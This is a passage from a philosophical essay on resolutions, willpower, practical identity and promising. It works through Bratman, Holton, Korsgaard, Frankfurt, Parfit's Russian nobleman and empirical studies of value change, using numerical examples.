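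Releasing oneself must therefore take more than giving in. On Kanygina's view, a weak-willed or negligent decision doesn't count as a release. Linda, a diabetic, eats cake after telling herself that a piece or two will do no harm, and she rightly feels guilty afterwards. But a man who has promised himself to save up for a laptop can release himself with a clear conscience after a pay rise. This is the best answer to Hobbes, but it means that a resolution restrains a later self only when that self's decision to cancel it would be weak-willed or negligent.

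Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution gives a person a reason to act much as a promise does, because she has assured herself of something and can plan around it. Liberman (2015), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, instead explains promises through resolutions, arguing that a promise expresses a resolution and gets part of its force from it. If Liberman is right, any weakness in resolutions also affects promises, although most promises have other sources of obligation.

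### A second glass of wine

Bratman (2005) describes someone with work to do after dinner who would enjoy a second glass of wine, but the wine would ruin that work. Call her Clara, and suppose the second glass is worth 6 to her and the work 10, but she counts anything not immediately in front of her at half its value.

| | Second glass | Evening's work |
|---|---|---|
| At noon | 3 | 5 |
| When the waiter brings the bottle | 6 | 5 |
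| The next morning, looking back | 3 | 5 |

Clara prefers the work for most of the day, the wine for a few minutes, and then the work again. Like Strotz's planner, she can foresee the change.

At noon she has to decide whether to go out. Dinner with one glass is worth another 2 to her, or 1 as she values it at noon. In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond distinguished naive from sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later added resolute choice. A naive chooser adopts the plan she likes best and assumes she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan she will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

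| | What she does | Value at noon | Value at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes out, has two glasses | 4 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Stays at home and works | 5 | 5 |
| Resolute | Goes out, has one glass, works | 6 | 7 |

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains his view that a plan should govern later choices only if the agent can defend it both when she makes it and when she has to act on it. Clara's resolute plan is better than staying at home from both points of view, by 6 to 5 at noon and by 7 to 5 at the table. But at the table she has already had her dinner, so she can only choose between keeping to the plan, which is worth 7, and abandoning it, which is worth 8. Parfit and MacIntosh raised the same difficulty about Gauthier's promisor, who has already received help by the time she has to repay it.

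McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, argues that a resolute agent never acts against her preferences among the actions available to her. Because she planned to stop at one glass, she now prefers to stop, even if she would rank having two higher apart from the plan. This makes her consistent, but it only describes someone whose preferences already respond to her plans. McClennen also wrote of a fair bargain between earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later self breaks the bargain.

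### The toxin puzzle and the no-regret condition

Resolve looks much less sensible in a case from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the winner receives the money by ten in the morning, hours before she would drink. She is then free to change her mind. She may not sign a penalty contract, hire a hitman to enforce her plan or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

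Suppose Clara gets this offer. If she plans to form the intention and then change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that she could not form the intention, or could do so only with extreme difficulty. He took intentions to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and although she has strong reason to *intend* to drink, she will have no reason to drink. A promise to herself might help if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, though Kavka called such people strange.

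By both McClennen's test and Gauthier's 1994 test, it seems she should drink. A million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither, and she would agree both at midnight and the next afternoon. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects Gauthier's argument and a parallel one that appeals to self-promises. Alberts writes in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thought resolute choice left people too little room to change their minds, while sophisticated choice couldn't explain why they should sometimes hold firm.

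In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman therefore proposed a no-regret condition. Sticking to an earlier intention against one's present ranking can be rational if, at the end of the plan, one would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. Clara will be glad the next morning if she stopped at one glass and sorry if she didn't, so the condition supports stopping. If she drinks the toxin, she will have been ill for a day for nothing, since the money was already hers, and if she pours it away, she will have no regrets. So the condition doesn't support drinking, and if she knows this in advance, she can't intend to drink either.

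The no-regret condition works for people who will come to agree with their earlier selves. It doesn't help the selfish promisor in the trust game, who after repaying would only wish she had kept the 10.

Philosophers disagree about why that later agreement should matter. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), Hinchman distinguishes Bratman's early defence, which appealed to the practical need for stable intentions, from a later one based on which attitudes speak for the agent. Hinchman doubts the later defence because an unwilling addict can have stable plans that don't speak for him. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he connects later agreement to self-trust instead. Looking back, a third self can ask whether the self who acted was right to trust the self who intended.

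### Keeping the question closed

Clara may well misjudge her future regrets if she has to work them out with the bottle in front of her. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton thinks she does better not to reconsider her resolution. Revising a resolution, in his terms, means changing it, while reconsidering it means reopening the question of whether to change it. Willpower is the ability to avoid reconsidering, and it takes effort. Holton notes that people's blood pressure and pulse go up when they try to control their emotions or attention.

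Holton distinguishes revising a resolution from reconsidering it to answer a problem that Bratman called bootstrapping. A young, healthy smoker has good reason to quit soon, but one cigarette this morning would do her almost no harm. She seems to have a reason to refuse it if she has resolved to quit today, but not if she has resolved to quit next week. Yet it would be odd if a decision alone could create that reason, since she could then make any silly act reasonable by resolving to do it. Holton argues that the resolution instead gives her a reason not to *reconsider*. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may not be enough to justify refusing the cigarette.

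Sun accepts that resolutions create reasons, but argues that, like promises, they don't make silly acts reasonable, because other reasons can outweigh them. A resolution to watch television instead of finishing a manuscript gives a weak reason, which the reasons for finishing easily outweigh. This reply works for silly resolutions, but Holton's reply better explains why the smoker does well not to start weighing reasons.

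Holton doesn't offer a complete test for when to reconsider, but he gives some guidance:

- If the wish to reconsider comes from the very desire that the resolution was meant to defeat, she should normally leave the question closed.
- There are exceptions when the resolution was trivial and the desire turns out to be unexpectedly strong, and justifiably so. Someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should drink if he becomes desperately thirsty.
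- She has grounds to reconsider if circumstances have changed so as to defeat the resolution's purpose, or if something far more important has come up.
- Giving up a resolution because she no longer believes what it was based on isn't weakness of will, unless her doubts are a rationalisation produced by the temptation.

So Clara may reconsider if she hears that her deadline has moved by a month, but not because the wine smells good. In the toxin case, two of these rules conflict. The money has arrived, so the intention has served its purpose, but the wish to avoid being ill is what the intention was meant to overcome. Holton thinks this conflict explains why people find the case so puzzling, and that anyone who does reconsider should pour the toxin away. He also thinks people who take turns doing favours do well to develop a habit of not reconsidering, provided others can recognise it. Unlike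 Bratman's condition, his account therefore offers the selfish promisor some help.

In his later book, Holton describes a resolution as two intentions, one to act and another not to let desire deflect the first. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) makes a similar objection and adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid. This is a fair objection to any account on which Clara has to *decide* not to reconsider, but Holton had already said that non-reconsideration must come from ingrained habit, since someone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun to. A habit can fail too, but it can work without Clara having to argue herself out of giving in.

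### Each choice as evidence

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained willpower as the use of personal rules, such as "one glass on working nights", rather than as a separate faculty. On his view, people treat each choice as evidence of whether they will keep the rule in future. Sun describes Ainslie's account of addiction as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and future selves. Each self would rather give in, but they all do better if every one of them holds out, and each relapse makes the next self less willing to try.

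At the table, the glass is worth 6 to Clara and the work 5, so she loses 1 by resisting. But seen from the table, each later evening is worth 5 to her if she resists and 3 if she gives in, a difference of 2. Resisting tonight is therefore worthwhile if it raises the number of later evenings on which she can expect to resist by more than 0.5.

According to Holton, this reasoning depends on two beliefs. Clara must think that if she resists tonight she will keep resisting, and that if she gives in tonight she won't resist later. If she expects to fail tomorrow whatever she does, she may as well drink tonight. If she is sure she will resist tomorrow anyway, one glass tonight does no further harm.

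Suppose her chance of resisting on any later evening rises in a straight line with her confidence that she can keep her rule, from 0.1 if she is certain she can't to 0.9 if she is certain she can. She starts out 50% confident. Each time she resists, the odds she gives herself of being able to keep the rule are multiplied by nine, and each time she lapses, they are divided by nine. The last column shows how many later evenings must depend on tonight's choice for resisting to be worthwhile, assuming her confidence doesn't change again after tonight.

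| Lapses so far | Later chance if she resists tonight | Later chance if she gives in | Evenings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 52 |

After three lapses she is so sure of failing that one good evening would barely change her expectations, so she has little reason to resist. Losing self-trust therefore makes further lapses more likely, even though the wine is no more tempting than before. Three good evenings also weaken her reason to resist, because one lapse would then hardly shake her confidence. She again needs 52 later evenings to make resisting worthwhile. A firm whose customers have nearly made up their minds about it can become careless for the same reason.

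*Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* gives the example of Dean, who stays up late because he doesn't trust himself to get any work done tomorrow even if he goes to bed early. The essay also constructs a formal agent that distrusts itself and keeps doing badly. Each successive self correctly predicts what the later ones will do and makes its best choice given that, so none has a reason to break the pattern.

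Holton doubts that personal rules explain most willpower. Many people give up smoking only after several attempts, so a well-informed smoker shouldn't believe that one lapse means she will never quit. He also points out that resisting temptation feels like a struggle, not like a stronger desire winning. He allows that believing one lapse would ruin everything can still motivate people to use the willpower they have. But this belief seems risky, because a smoker who holds it has no reason to refuse a second cigarette after smoking one.

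### Whether past plans have any authority

Holton and Bratman both give yesterday's plan some authority over today's choice. Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons*, denies that it has any special authority. On his time-slice view, rationality concerns a person at a moment, and her relation to her earlier self is no different in kind from her relation to somebody else. So when the waiter arrives, the plan Clara made at noon has no more authority over her than a plan her sister made for her.

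Hedden's view still leaves her some reasons to stop at one glass. She may believe now that she judged better at noon, and his view lets present beliefs count. This helps if the wine has distorted her judgement about what the work is worth, but not if, as in the first table, she knows all the facts and simply wants the wine more.

Bratman replies with Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man can't compare the two values, decides to stay, and later changes his mind. Each decision fits something he cares about, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well over time, because his second intention does not carry on from his first. Bratman compares planning to acting with other people, where each person relies on the others' intentions and fits her own plans to theirs.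 Someone who sticks to a plan is, in a way, acting together with herself.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one norm applies across time, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, defends a genuine requirement of stability over time against John Broome's attempt to explain it by what rationality requires at each moment. But a follower of Hedden could agree that the young man is missing something valuable and still deny that he is irrational. If the young man doesn't now care about governing himself over time, it is hard to see what the planners can say to change his mind.

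Luca Ferrero takes a position between the two in *Making Up One's Self* (2002). An earlier commitment settles what a person does only if she renews it when she acts. To save effort, she can adopt her earlier assessment without going through all the reasons again. She can also plan without binding herself, because she can predict what she will decide if she expects to remain rational. But she can predict this only if her values last, since equally good reasoning from different values may lead to a different decision.

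### When the change is permanent

Suppose Clara comes to care less about her work over several years, so that an evening of it is worth only 4 to her. At noon she now prefers, by 3 to 2, to have the second glass later, and the next morning she will still prefer to have had it. The no-regret condition no longer supports her old resolution, because she won't regret breaking it. McClennen requires that she be able to defend the resolution at the time of action, and she can't do so unless it still brings her something she wants. Holton justifies willpower by its usefulness for achieving long-term goals, but she no longer has the goals this resolution served.

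She may keep part of the plan. Bratman's example is a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still intends to get a law degree. Ainslie's account also gives her a reason to be careful, because breaking a rule can damage her trust in herself even if she no longer cares about what it protected. She can limit the damage by openly ending the rule at noon instead of breaking it at the table.

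At the table she may be unable to tell which kind of change this is, because a passing wish for wine and a lasting loss of interest in her work could feel alike. But the passing wish will be gone by morning. She could therefore allow herself to drop a resolution only when she isn't tempted, and only if she still wants to a month later. This rule would also make it harder to release herself, as Schofield's objection requires. It doesn't protect against slow drift, which repeated lapses can cause. A student who keeps missing lectures to play cards may stop caring about his degree and end up glad that he left. The no-regret condition then gives his original resolution no support, even though he made it to avoid becoming that person.

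Parfit's Russian nobleman makes his resolution to guard against a lasting change in his values. The later wish to abandon his youthful ideals is the kind of desire the resolution is meant to defeat, so by Holton's first piece of guidance, he should not reconsider it. A person can refuse to reconsider for an evening, but the nobleman would have to keep refusing for decades. Willpower takes effort, and by then he may have lost the values that would move him to make that effort, so he is wise to rely on his wife.

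## Practical identity as a source of commitment

Parfit's nobleman also tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. People express something similar when they turn down a bribe by saying they couldn't live with themselves. Someone who feels this way keeps her commitment because breaking it would mean no longer being who she is.

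Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) bases obligation on practical identity, the description under which a person values herself. *Commitments of a Divided Self* (Moland 2008) explains her view that people can step back from their desires, so they need reasons to act on one and not another, and they get these reasons from their practical identities. A teacher who would like to fail an annoying student has a reason not to, because fair grading is part of being a teacher. If she fails the student anyway, she damages the description under which she values herself. Korsgaard says that a person who destroys a fundamental part of her identity by acting against it "could just as well be dead", and that the obligation not to do so is unconditional.

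### One life to lead

Parfit argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next, and that a person is just a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. A promisor who believed this might wonder why she should act for whoever occupies her body next year. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard accepts Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument but replies that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

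She starts with what unifies an agent at a single moment. When surgeons cut the nerves that join the two halves of the brain, the halves can work separately. If each half tried to move the limbs in a different way, neither would get anything done. Because they share one body, they have to settle on one action, and a person with conflicting desires has to do the same. A person who deliberates also thinks of herself as choosing among her desires, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, so she has to identify with some principle or way of choosing.

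Careers and friendships extend this unity over time. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Even if a succession of agents occupied one body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. But she thinks the picture of successive agents is misleading, because it assumes that the present agent has reasons that don't involve the later ones. A medical student who studies tonight does so as a future doctor, and without that future she would have no reason to study.

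Parfit liked to compare a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison to a state, which exists once people on a territory have adopted a way of settling conflicts and planning together. The comparison suits commitments, since a state can sign a treaty that its next government has to honour. But a state can also amend its constitution, and the medical student could likewise leave for drama school and still have one life to lead. Korsgaard's argument explains why an agent needs some continuing identity, but it gives the agent much less reason to keep her current one. Korsgaard says that people can "shed" particular identities, and that the only thing they can't shed is the need to have some.

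### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Harry Frankfurt starts from what people already care about. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought to give her baby up for adoption. When the moment comes, nobody is stopping her and she still has her reasons, but she cannot bring herself to act on them. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. A *Book review* of his *The Importance of What We Care About* notes that such a person doesn't typically feel that something has overcome her will, because the compulsion is, or at least fits with, what she wills. On Frankfurt's view, people don't choose what they love, and what they love limits what they can treat as a reason.

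Bernard Williams had a similar idea, which he called a ground project. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes it as a desire closely tied to a person's existence that gives his life meaning and carries him into the future. It need not be selfish, and may even require him to sacrifice himself. Bonds and reputations constrain a person because he could lose something he will want later. They do little to constrain someone whose ground project is at stake, because he may not much want a future without it.

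A commitment of this kind is stronger than an ordinary preference for keeping one's word. Beth, who minds breaking a promise as much as losing 6, would keep the money in the trust game if it were worth more than 11 to her. A promisor who can't bring herself to cheat would repay any sum. Her incapacity has the same effect as removing an option in Schelling's sense, except that the option is still available and she can't will herself to take it.

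### When other people can rely on an identity

Suppose the promisor belongs to a religious community whose members never break their word. The first player can rely on her membership only if she would rather give up the 5 she gains by keeping the money than leave the community or stay in it as a cheat. If she belongs only because she enjoys the Sunday mornings, she may well prefer to keep the money.

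He also has to tell her apart from someone who only dresses like a member. Her past sacrifices are better evidence than her words. If he saw her lose a job because she wouldn't lie to a customer, he saw her do something a pretender would have had good reason to avoid.

She must also not be free to choose her identity when the debt falls due. If she could resign that morning without regret, the reversion problem would return. Most people can't do this, partly because a long-standing identity involves others. Her husband, friends and employer all know her as a member, and she would have to explain herself to each of them.

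An identity of this kind, like Beth's preference for keeping her word, protects better against deliberate revision than against drift or outside modification. Someone can lose her faith over ten years without deciding to, and may not notice until she has to act on it.

### Someone who could swap identities

Suppose a man can become a devout Catholic in the morning and a convinced atheist in the afternoon. As a Catholic, he sincerely prays and promises to raise his children in the Church. It is doubtful whether he has a practical identity.

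*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* describes Frankfurt's argument that unless a person discovers limits to what he can care about, his decisions will be arbitrary and his will too empty to be autonomous. For example, a man might have a faith in the morning that rules nothing out, and lose it by the afternoon. If he can revise everything he cares about in this way, he has nothing fixed to guide his decision about what to become.

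The same essay defends the opposite view, on which people can form cares of their own by following norms, without Frankfurt's fixed limits. Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* goes further and makes the freedom to change what one cares about central to being a person. Frankfurt's own example provides a good argument for this side. The mother was physically able to hand over her baby, but she couldn't bring herself to do it, and that showed her identity. Likewise, a Catholic who could become an atheist by pressing a button, but finds pressing it unthinkable, has passed something like the pill test and surely has an identity.

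So an observer who knows that the man can swap still needs to know what governs the swaps. If he changes his religion whenever it benefits him, his constant identity is that of someone who does what benefits him, and the first player should treat him as selfish. If he changes only when he meets an argument he can't answer, his promise is good until he meets one. If nothing governs the swaps, I think Frankfurt is right about him, and nobody should rely on what he says in the morning.

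### Commitments by willing

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives choice a much larger role. Suppose Harry needs a kidney. His barista has no special reason to give him one, but a woman who has committed herself to Harry may have such a reason. According to Chang, she created it by *willing* that his needs be reasons for her. Rationality didn't require her to do this, and she wouldn't have made a mistake by staying uncommitted. Kantians try to derive all practical reasons from what a rational will must choose, whereas Chang claims only that some reasons come from what people are free to will.

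Chang calls these commitments internal and distinguishes them from promises, which the other person must know about. So a person can commit to a film star while alone in the living room. In the romantic comedies Chang uses as an illustration, Jill won't commit to Jack until he has privately resolved that she is the one. Without that resolution, his wedding vow would still create the same obligation, but it would ring hollow.

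Chang's account explains better than Frankfurt's how someone takes on a new identity, such as a wife's or a novelist's, when she could reasonably have chosen another, but it gives other people less reassurance that she will keep it. If she created the reason by willing it, she can presumably end it the same way, which is close to what Hobbes said about people who bind themselves. Jill also can't observe Jack's resolution, so she has to judge by what he does.

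Hinchman, in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues against Korsgaard's claim that an agent must identify with a principle that she expects to keep guiding her. Korsgaard argued that someone who decides for a single occasion, without regard to other occasions, can't distinguish herself from the impulse that moves her. Hinchman thinks she can do so without a principle, by anticipating how her later self will judge her self-trust. On this account, the authority of a commitment depends on how the person's selves at different times are related, and doesn't require them to share an identity.

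Hinchman also rejects David Velleman's argument that agency itself favours sincerity. Velleman argued that someone who falsely offers to cooperate can't form a stable understanding of what she is doing. If she imagines her plan from the other player's point of view, she imagines him seeing through it, so she should drop it. But if he sees that she has dropped it, it might work after all, so she should take it up again, and so on without end. Hinchman replies that she can explain the plan perfectly well to an imaginary accomplice. This reply seems right, so first players can't count on liars being confused about themselves.

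### Inferring one's values from one's acts

In *A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006) drop the assumption, made so far, that the agent knows what she cares about. In their model, people often don't know their values and infer them from their past actions. This gives people a reason to act in ways that will let them think well of their values later.

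Suppose Nora has spent twenty years in a community where people deal on trust. If she values that life, the prospect of growing old there is worth 12 to her, and if she doesn't, it is worth nothing. She could now keep some money that she promised to repay. Repaying it would leave her worse off by 5, or by only 3 if she values that life, because she would then get some satisfaction from repaying. She knows today whether she values it, but there is an even chance that by next year she will have forgotten and will have to judge by what she did. Without that evidence, she would put the probability that she values it at 0.3.

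If only people who cared repaid, repaying would later convince Nora that she cares, and keeping the money would convince her that she doesn't. The first belief is worth 12 more to her than the second, but repaying gains her only 6 on average, since she may remember her real feelings anyway. A Nora who cares therefore repays, although her satisfaction alone would not have been enough. A Nora who doesn't care is also tempted, because 6 is more than the 5 that repaying costs her. But if she always repaid, repaying would prove nothing, so in equilibrium she repays about 9 percent of the time. Repayment then leaves her five sixths sure that she cares, which is worth exactly 5 on average, the same as the cost of repaying.

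| Nora's situation | Repays if she cares | Repays if she doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Always | 9% |
| The life is worth 24 to someone who cares | Always | 60% |
| She will remember her feelings with chance 0.8 | Never | Never |
| She starts out 0.6 sure that she cares | Never | Never |

The second row illustrates what Bénabou and Tirole call escalating commitment. The more someone has built up around an identity, the more she loses by doubting it, so she keeps investing in it even if she gets little else in return. In the third row, Nora has too little need of evidence about herself. In the last, she is so sure of herself that one lapse would hardly shake her, much as a trusted firm can slack without losing much trust. There are other equilibria in that case, and the model selects the one that is best for both kinds of Nora. If an embarrassment lowered her confidence from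 0.6 to 0.4, a Nora who cared would always repay. Bénabou and Tirole connect this with experiments in which people who believed they had harmed someone became more willing to agree to a good deed.

The model also offers an explanation of why some acts seem unthinkable. A person who wants to believe that she would never sell her vote may refuse to consider any price, because doing so might reveal that she would sell. Frankfurt's volitional necessity and a protected belief about oneself could look the same to an observer. But the protected belief, unlike volitional necessity, is vulnerable to anything that reminds the person of her real motives.

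The model keeps Nora's true values fixed, but it suggests how an identity might outlast the values behind it. If she stops caring and doesn't notice, she will still infer from her record of repaying that she is the sort of person who repays. In another version of the model, where people lack willpower, such a belief is useful because it helps them persevere. In the version above, the investment is wasteful on average, because people can't all end up with too high an opinion of themselves.

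### How long people's values last

The figure used so far for the hazard of change was made up. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, give some idea of the actual hazard, though *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that few have followed adults' values for more than three years.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They measured nine values, including benevolence, security and power, seven times. For each value, they compared how people ranked relative to one another in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.44, where 1 means that everyone kept the same rank and 0 means that the earlier ranks predicted nothing.

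Even between 2008 and 2009, the correlation was only 0.53. Few people can have changed that much in a year, so most of the shortfall is probably noise in the questionnaire. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough upper limit of 0.83 for the true correlation over twelve years. If ratings follow a bell curve, 65 to 81 percent of the people who valued something more than the average person did in 2008 still did so in 2020. That is a loss of about 2 to 4 percent a year, well below the hazard of 0.1 in the earlier examples. This rate is only a loose guide to *h*, because a promise may depend on a value staying much stronger than average, or only on its not disappearing.

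People also differed widely in how stable their values were. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values at the start and at the end. The mean correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and a few had nearly reversed their order. Millennials, the youngest group, were the least stable, at 0.48. Their ratings of benevolence, which probably matters more for keeping promises than most of the other values, had a correlation of only 0.25 over the twelve years, compared with 0.49 for baby boomers.

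Germans show a similar pattern. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and the other of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. They found that all the values they measured kept changing up to age 40. On average, people came to care more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. This shift should make the average promisor more reliable, but an individual promisor's values may shift the other way.

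### Whether people see the change coming

People may be poor judges of how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported for the same decade of life. The gap shrank with age but remained among those over 50. The researchers found similar gaps for preferences such as favourite food and best friend, among 7,130 people, and for personality, among 7,519, though the personality gap did not shrink with age.

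The obvious weakness is that nobody followed these people to see how much they changed. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the older group might have exaggerated their past changes. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality. In a separate study that tested people twice, about nine years apart, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. Their participants' memories implied 0.51 and their predictions implied 0.65, so the predictions seem to have been wrong. They had no such check for values.

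Jarrett also reports the objection that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. For someone equally likely to become more or less interested in power, the best prediction is no change. The gap remained when the researchers asked 1,163 people simply how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The researchers also found that people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years but only $80 to see their old favourite now. This result is easier to explain away, because the old favourite may have got worse since.

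Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did use repeated measurements, from 2,390 Americans over about 18 years. They asked people how satisfied with life they expected to be in ten years and compared these predictions with the satisfaction people reported about nine years later. About 38 percent predicted the amount of change accurately, 26 percent expected too much and 36 percent too little. Harris and Busseri count this against the illusion because most people did not expect too little change, although more people expected too little than too much. The study also concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a value.

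The illusion about values is therefore plausible but unproven. In *Forever young* (2024), children aged 4 to 11 showed the same pattern about themselves but not about other people. If adults also differ in this way, a first player may judge the promisor's risk of changing better than she does, and he shouldn't treat her confidence as evidence that she won't change.

### Identities that loosen, conflict or do harm

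Moland doubts that losing an identity is usually as terrible as Korsgaard claims. People often fail in their obligations without falling apart. If a man saves his drowning wife because he would otherwise disintegrate, she might complain that he was thinking about himself. On Frankfurt's account, the husband saves her because he loves her, which describes most such acts better. Love is also a better reason to rely on him, since he would still want to save her even if he thought he could live with himself after letting her drown.

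People also give up identities for ordinary reasons. In one of Moland's examples, a doctor leaves medicine because she dislikes how insurers manage health care and wants to spend more time at home. Her working hours would have been relevant to anyone relying on promises she made as a doctor.

Most people have several identities, which can require different things. An officer who is also a father may have to choose between his post and his sick child, and his colleagues need to know which he puts first. Bénabou and Tirole add that investing in one identity can weaken another. An immigrant who learns the local customs may come to see himself as caring less about the old ones, so he may refuse to learn them even when learning them would clearly help him.

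An identity can also bind someone to do harm. Williams accepted that a ground project may conflict radically with morality, and Chang says that one can commit oneself to serial murder or to the devil. In the threat game, an owner who sees himself as a man who never backs down will fight an entrant at a loss, and the entrant should believe his threat. G. A. Cohen raised the problem with Korsgaard, using the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. She replied that his obligations are in a sense real, but that if he reflected far enough he would have to give up the role, because he would see that he must value other people's humanity as well as his own. If she is right, others can rely on his commitments as a Mafioso only if he doesn't reflect that far.

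## Promises made by someone who later changes

A Mafioso who gives up the role after reflection may still owe something to the people who relied on him, because losing interest in a promise doesn't normally cancel it. The question is harder when either the person who made the promise or the person who received it has changed so much that it is unclear whether they are still the same person.

### The Russian nobleman and his wife

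In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and says that the man asking would be only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

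Most people think that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to them. Odysseus at the mast and a smoker begging for cigarettes are exceptions because temptation or addiction impairs their judgement, but the nobleman's judgement is unimpaired. He can release his wife even though her promise was about this very request. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can think herself still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else. He finds this belief natural. She loved the young man, and she may feel that he has gone and that nobody can now release her, as if she had promised a dying friend to help his children.

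In this story, only the wife makes a promise. Suppose the young man had also promised the land to the peasants. Parfit thinks one can promise to help a person and all of that person's later selves, but he doubts whether anyone can commit his own later selves, since people can commit only themselves. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he asked whether a later self "starts with a clean slate", and thought this more plausible if personal identity consists only in psychological connections that can weaken. In 1984, he claimed that weaker connections plausibly weaken the obligation.

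| | His promise to the peasants | Her promise to him |
|---|---|---|
| He is still the same man | Binds him | He can release her |
| He is a new self and she is not | Does not bind him | Nobody can release her |
| Both are new selves | Does not bind him | Does not bind her |

By asking his wife to treat his later self as somebody else, the young man would make her promise firmer but his own weaker.

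Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues for a view like the one in the last row. If twenty years have made the husband a different person, they have probably made the wife one too, or at least weakened her obligation. Beck also argues that if the young man can't commit his later self, he can't sign a document giving away land that only his later self will inherit. And the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he keeps some right to release his wife from her promise, because she made it to the whole man and not just to his socialist side.

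Beck thinks that if Parfit were right, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. This conclusion is too strong if obligations weaken only gradually, since a promise due in two years would still be mostly binding. The objection about the land is harder to answer because the young man never owned it.

People might also claim to be new selves to escape their debts. Parfit replies that a man who says his past self robbed the bank this morning is obviously insincere, whereas the wife in his example can't choose what she believes about her husband. But a promisor could sincerely come to believe that he is a new self, and the person he owes would have no say in it. Korsgaard would answer that he has practical reasons to regard himself as the same agent.

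### What the main theories of promising imply

Suppose the promisor in the trust game is clearly the same woman, but no longer cares about the first player or his farm. Most of the theories of promising reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imply that she still has to repay him, though their reasons differ.

On normative power theories, people can create obligations simply by declaring them. H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over what the promisor does in that matter. David Owens adds that people often want this authority for its own sake, not only to predict what others will do. The first player keeps his authority whatever the promisor comes to care about, and only he can give it up. According to Joseph Raz, a promise also gives the promisor a reason to disregard most of the reasons against keeping it, presumably including her new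 dislike of farm work.

John Rawls based the obligation to keep a promise on a social practice. If the practice of promising is just and someone has chosen to use it, fairness requires her to follow its rules, because otherwise she would be taking advantage of everyone who does. The rules allow some excuses, so in principle they could excuse people whose values have changed, but a practice that excused anyone who had stopped caring would be of little use. The practice also lets the person who received the promise release her from it. Liberman doubts that promises need such a practice, and cites Scanlon's example of two hunters from different societies who promise across a river to return each other's weapons.

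Scanlon explains the obligation by the expectations the promisor creates. If she deliberately assures the first player that she will repay, and both know that he wants this assurance, she must repay unless he releases her or she has some special justification. This obligation doesn't depend on her values staying the same. Warning him that she has changed isn't enough, because she led him to expect repayment unless *he* agreed otherwise. Judith Jarvis Thomson also requires that he lose something by relying on her. On Thomson's view, a promisor who changes might escape the obligation by telling him before he helps.

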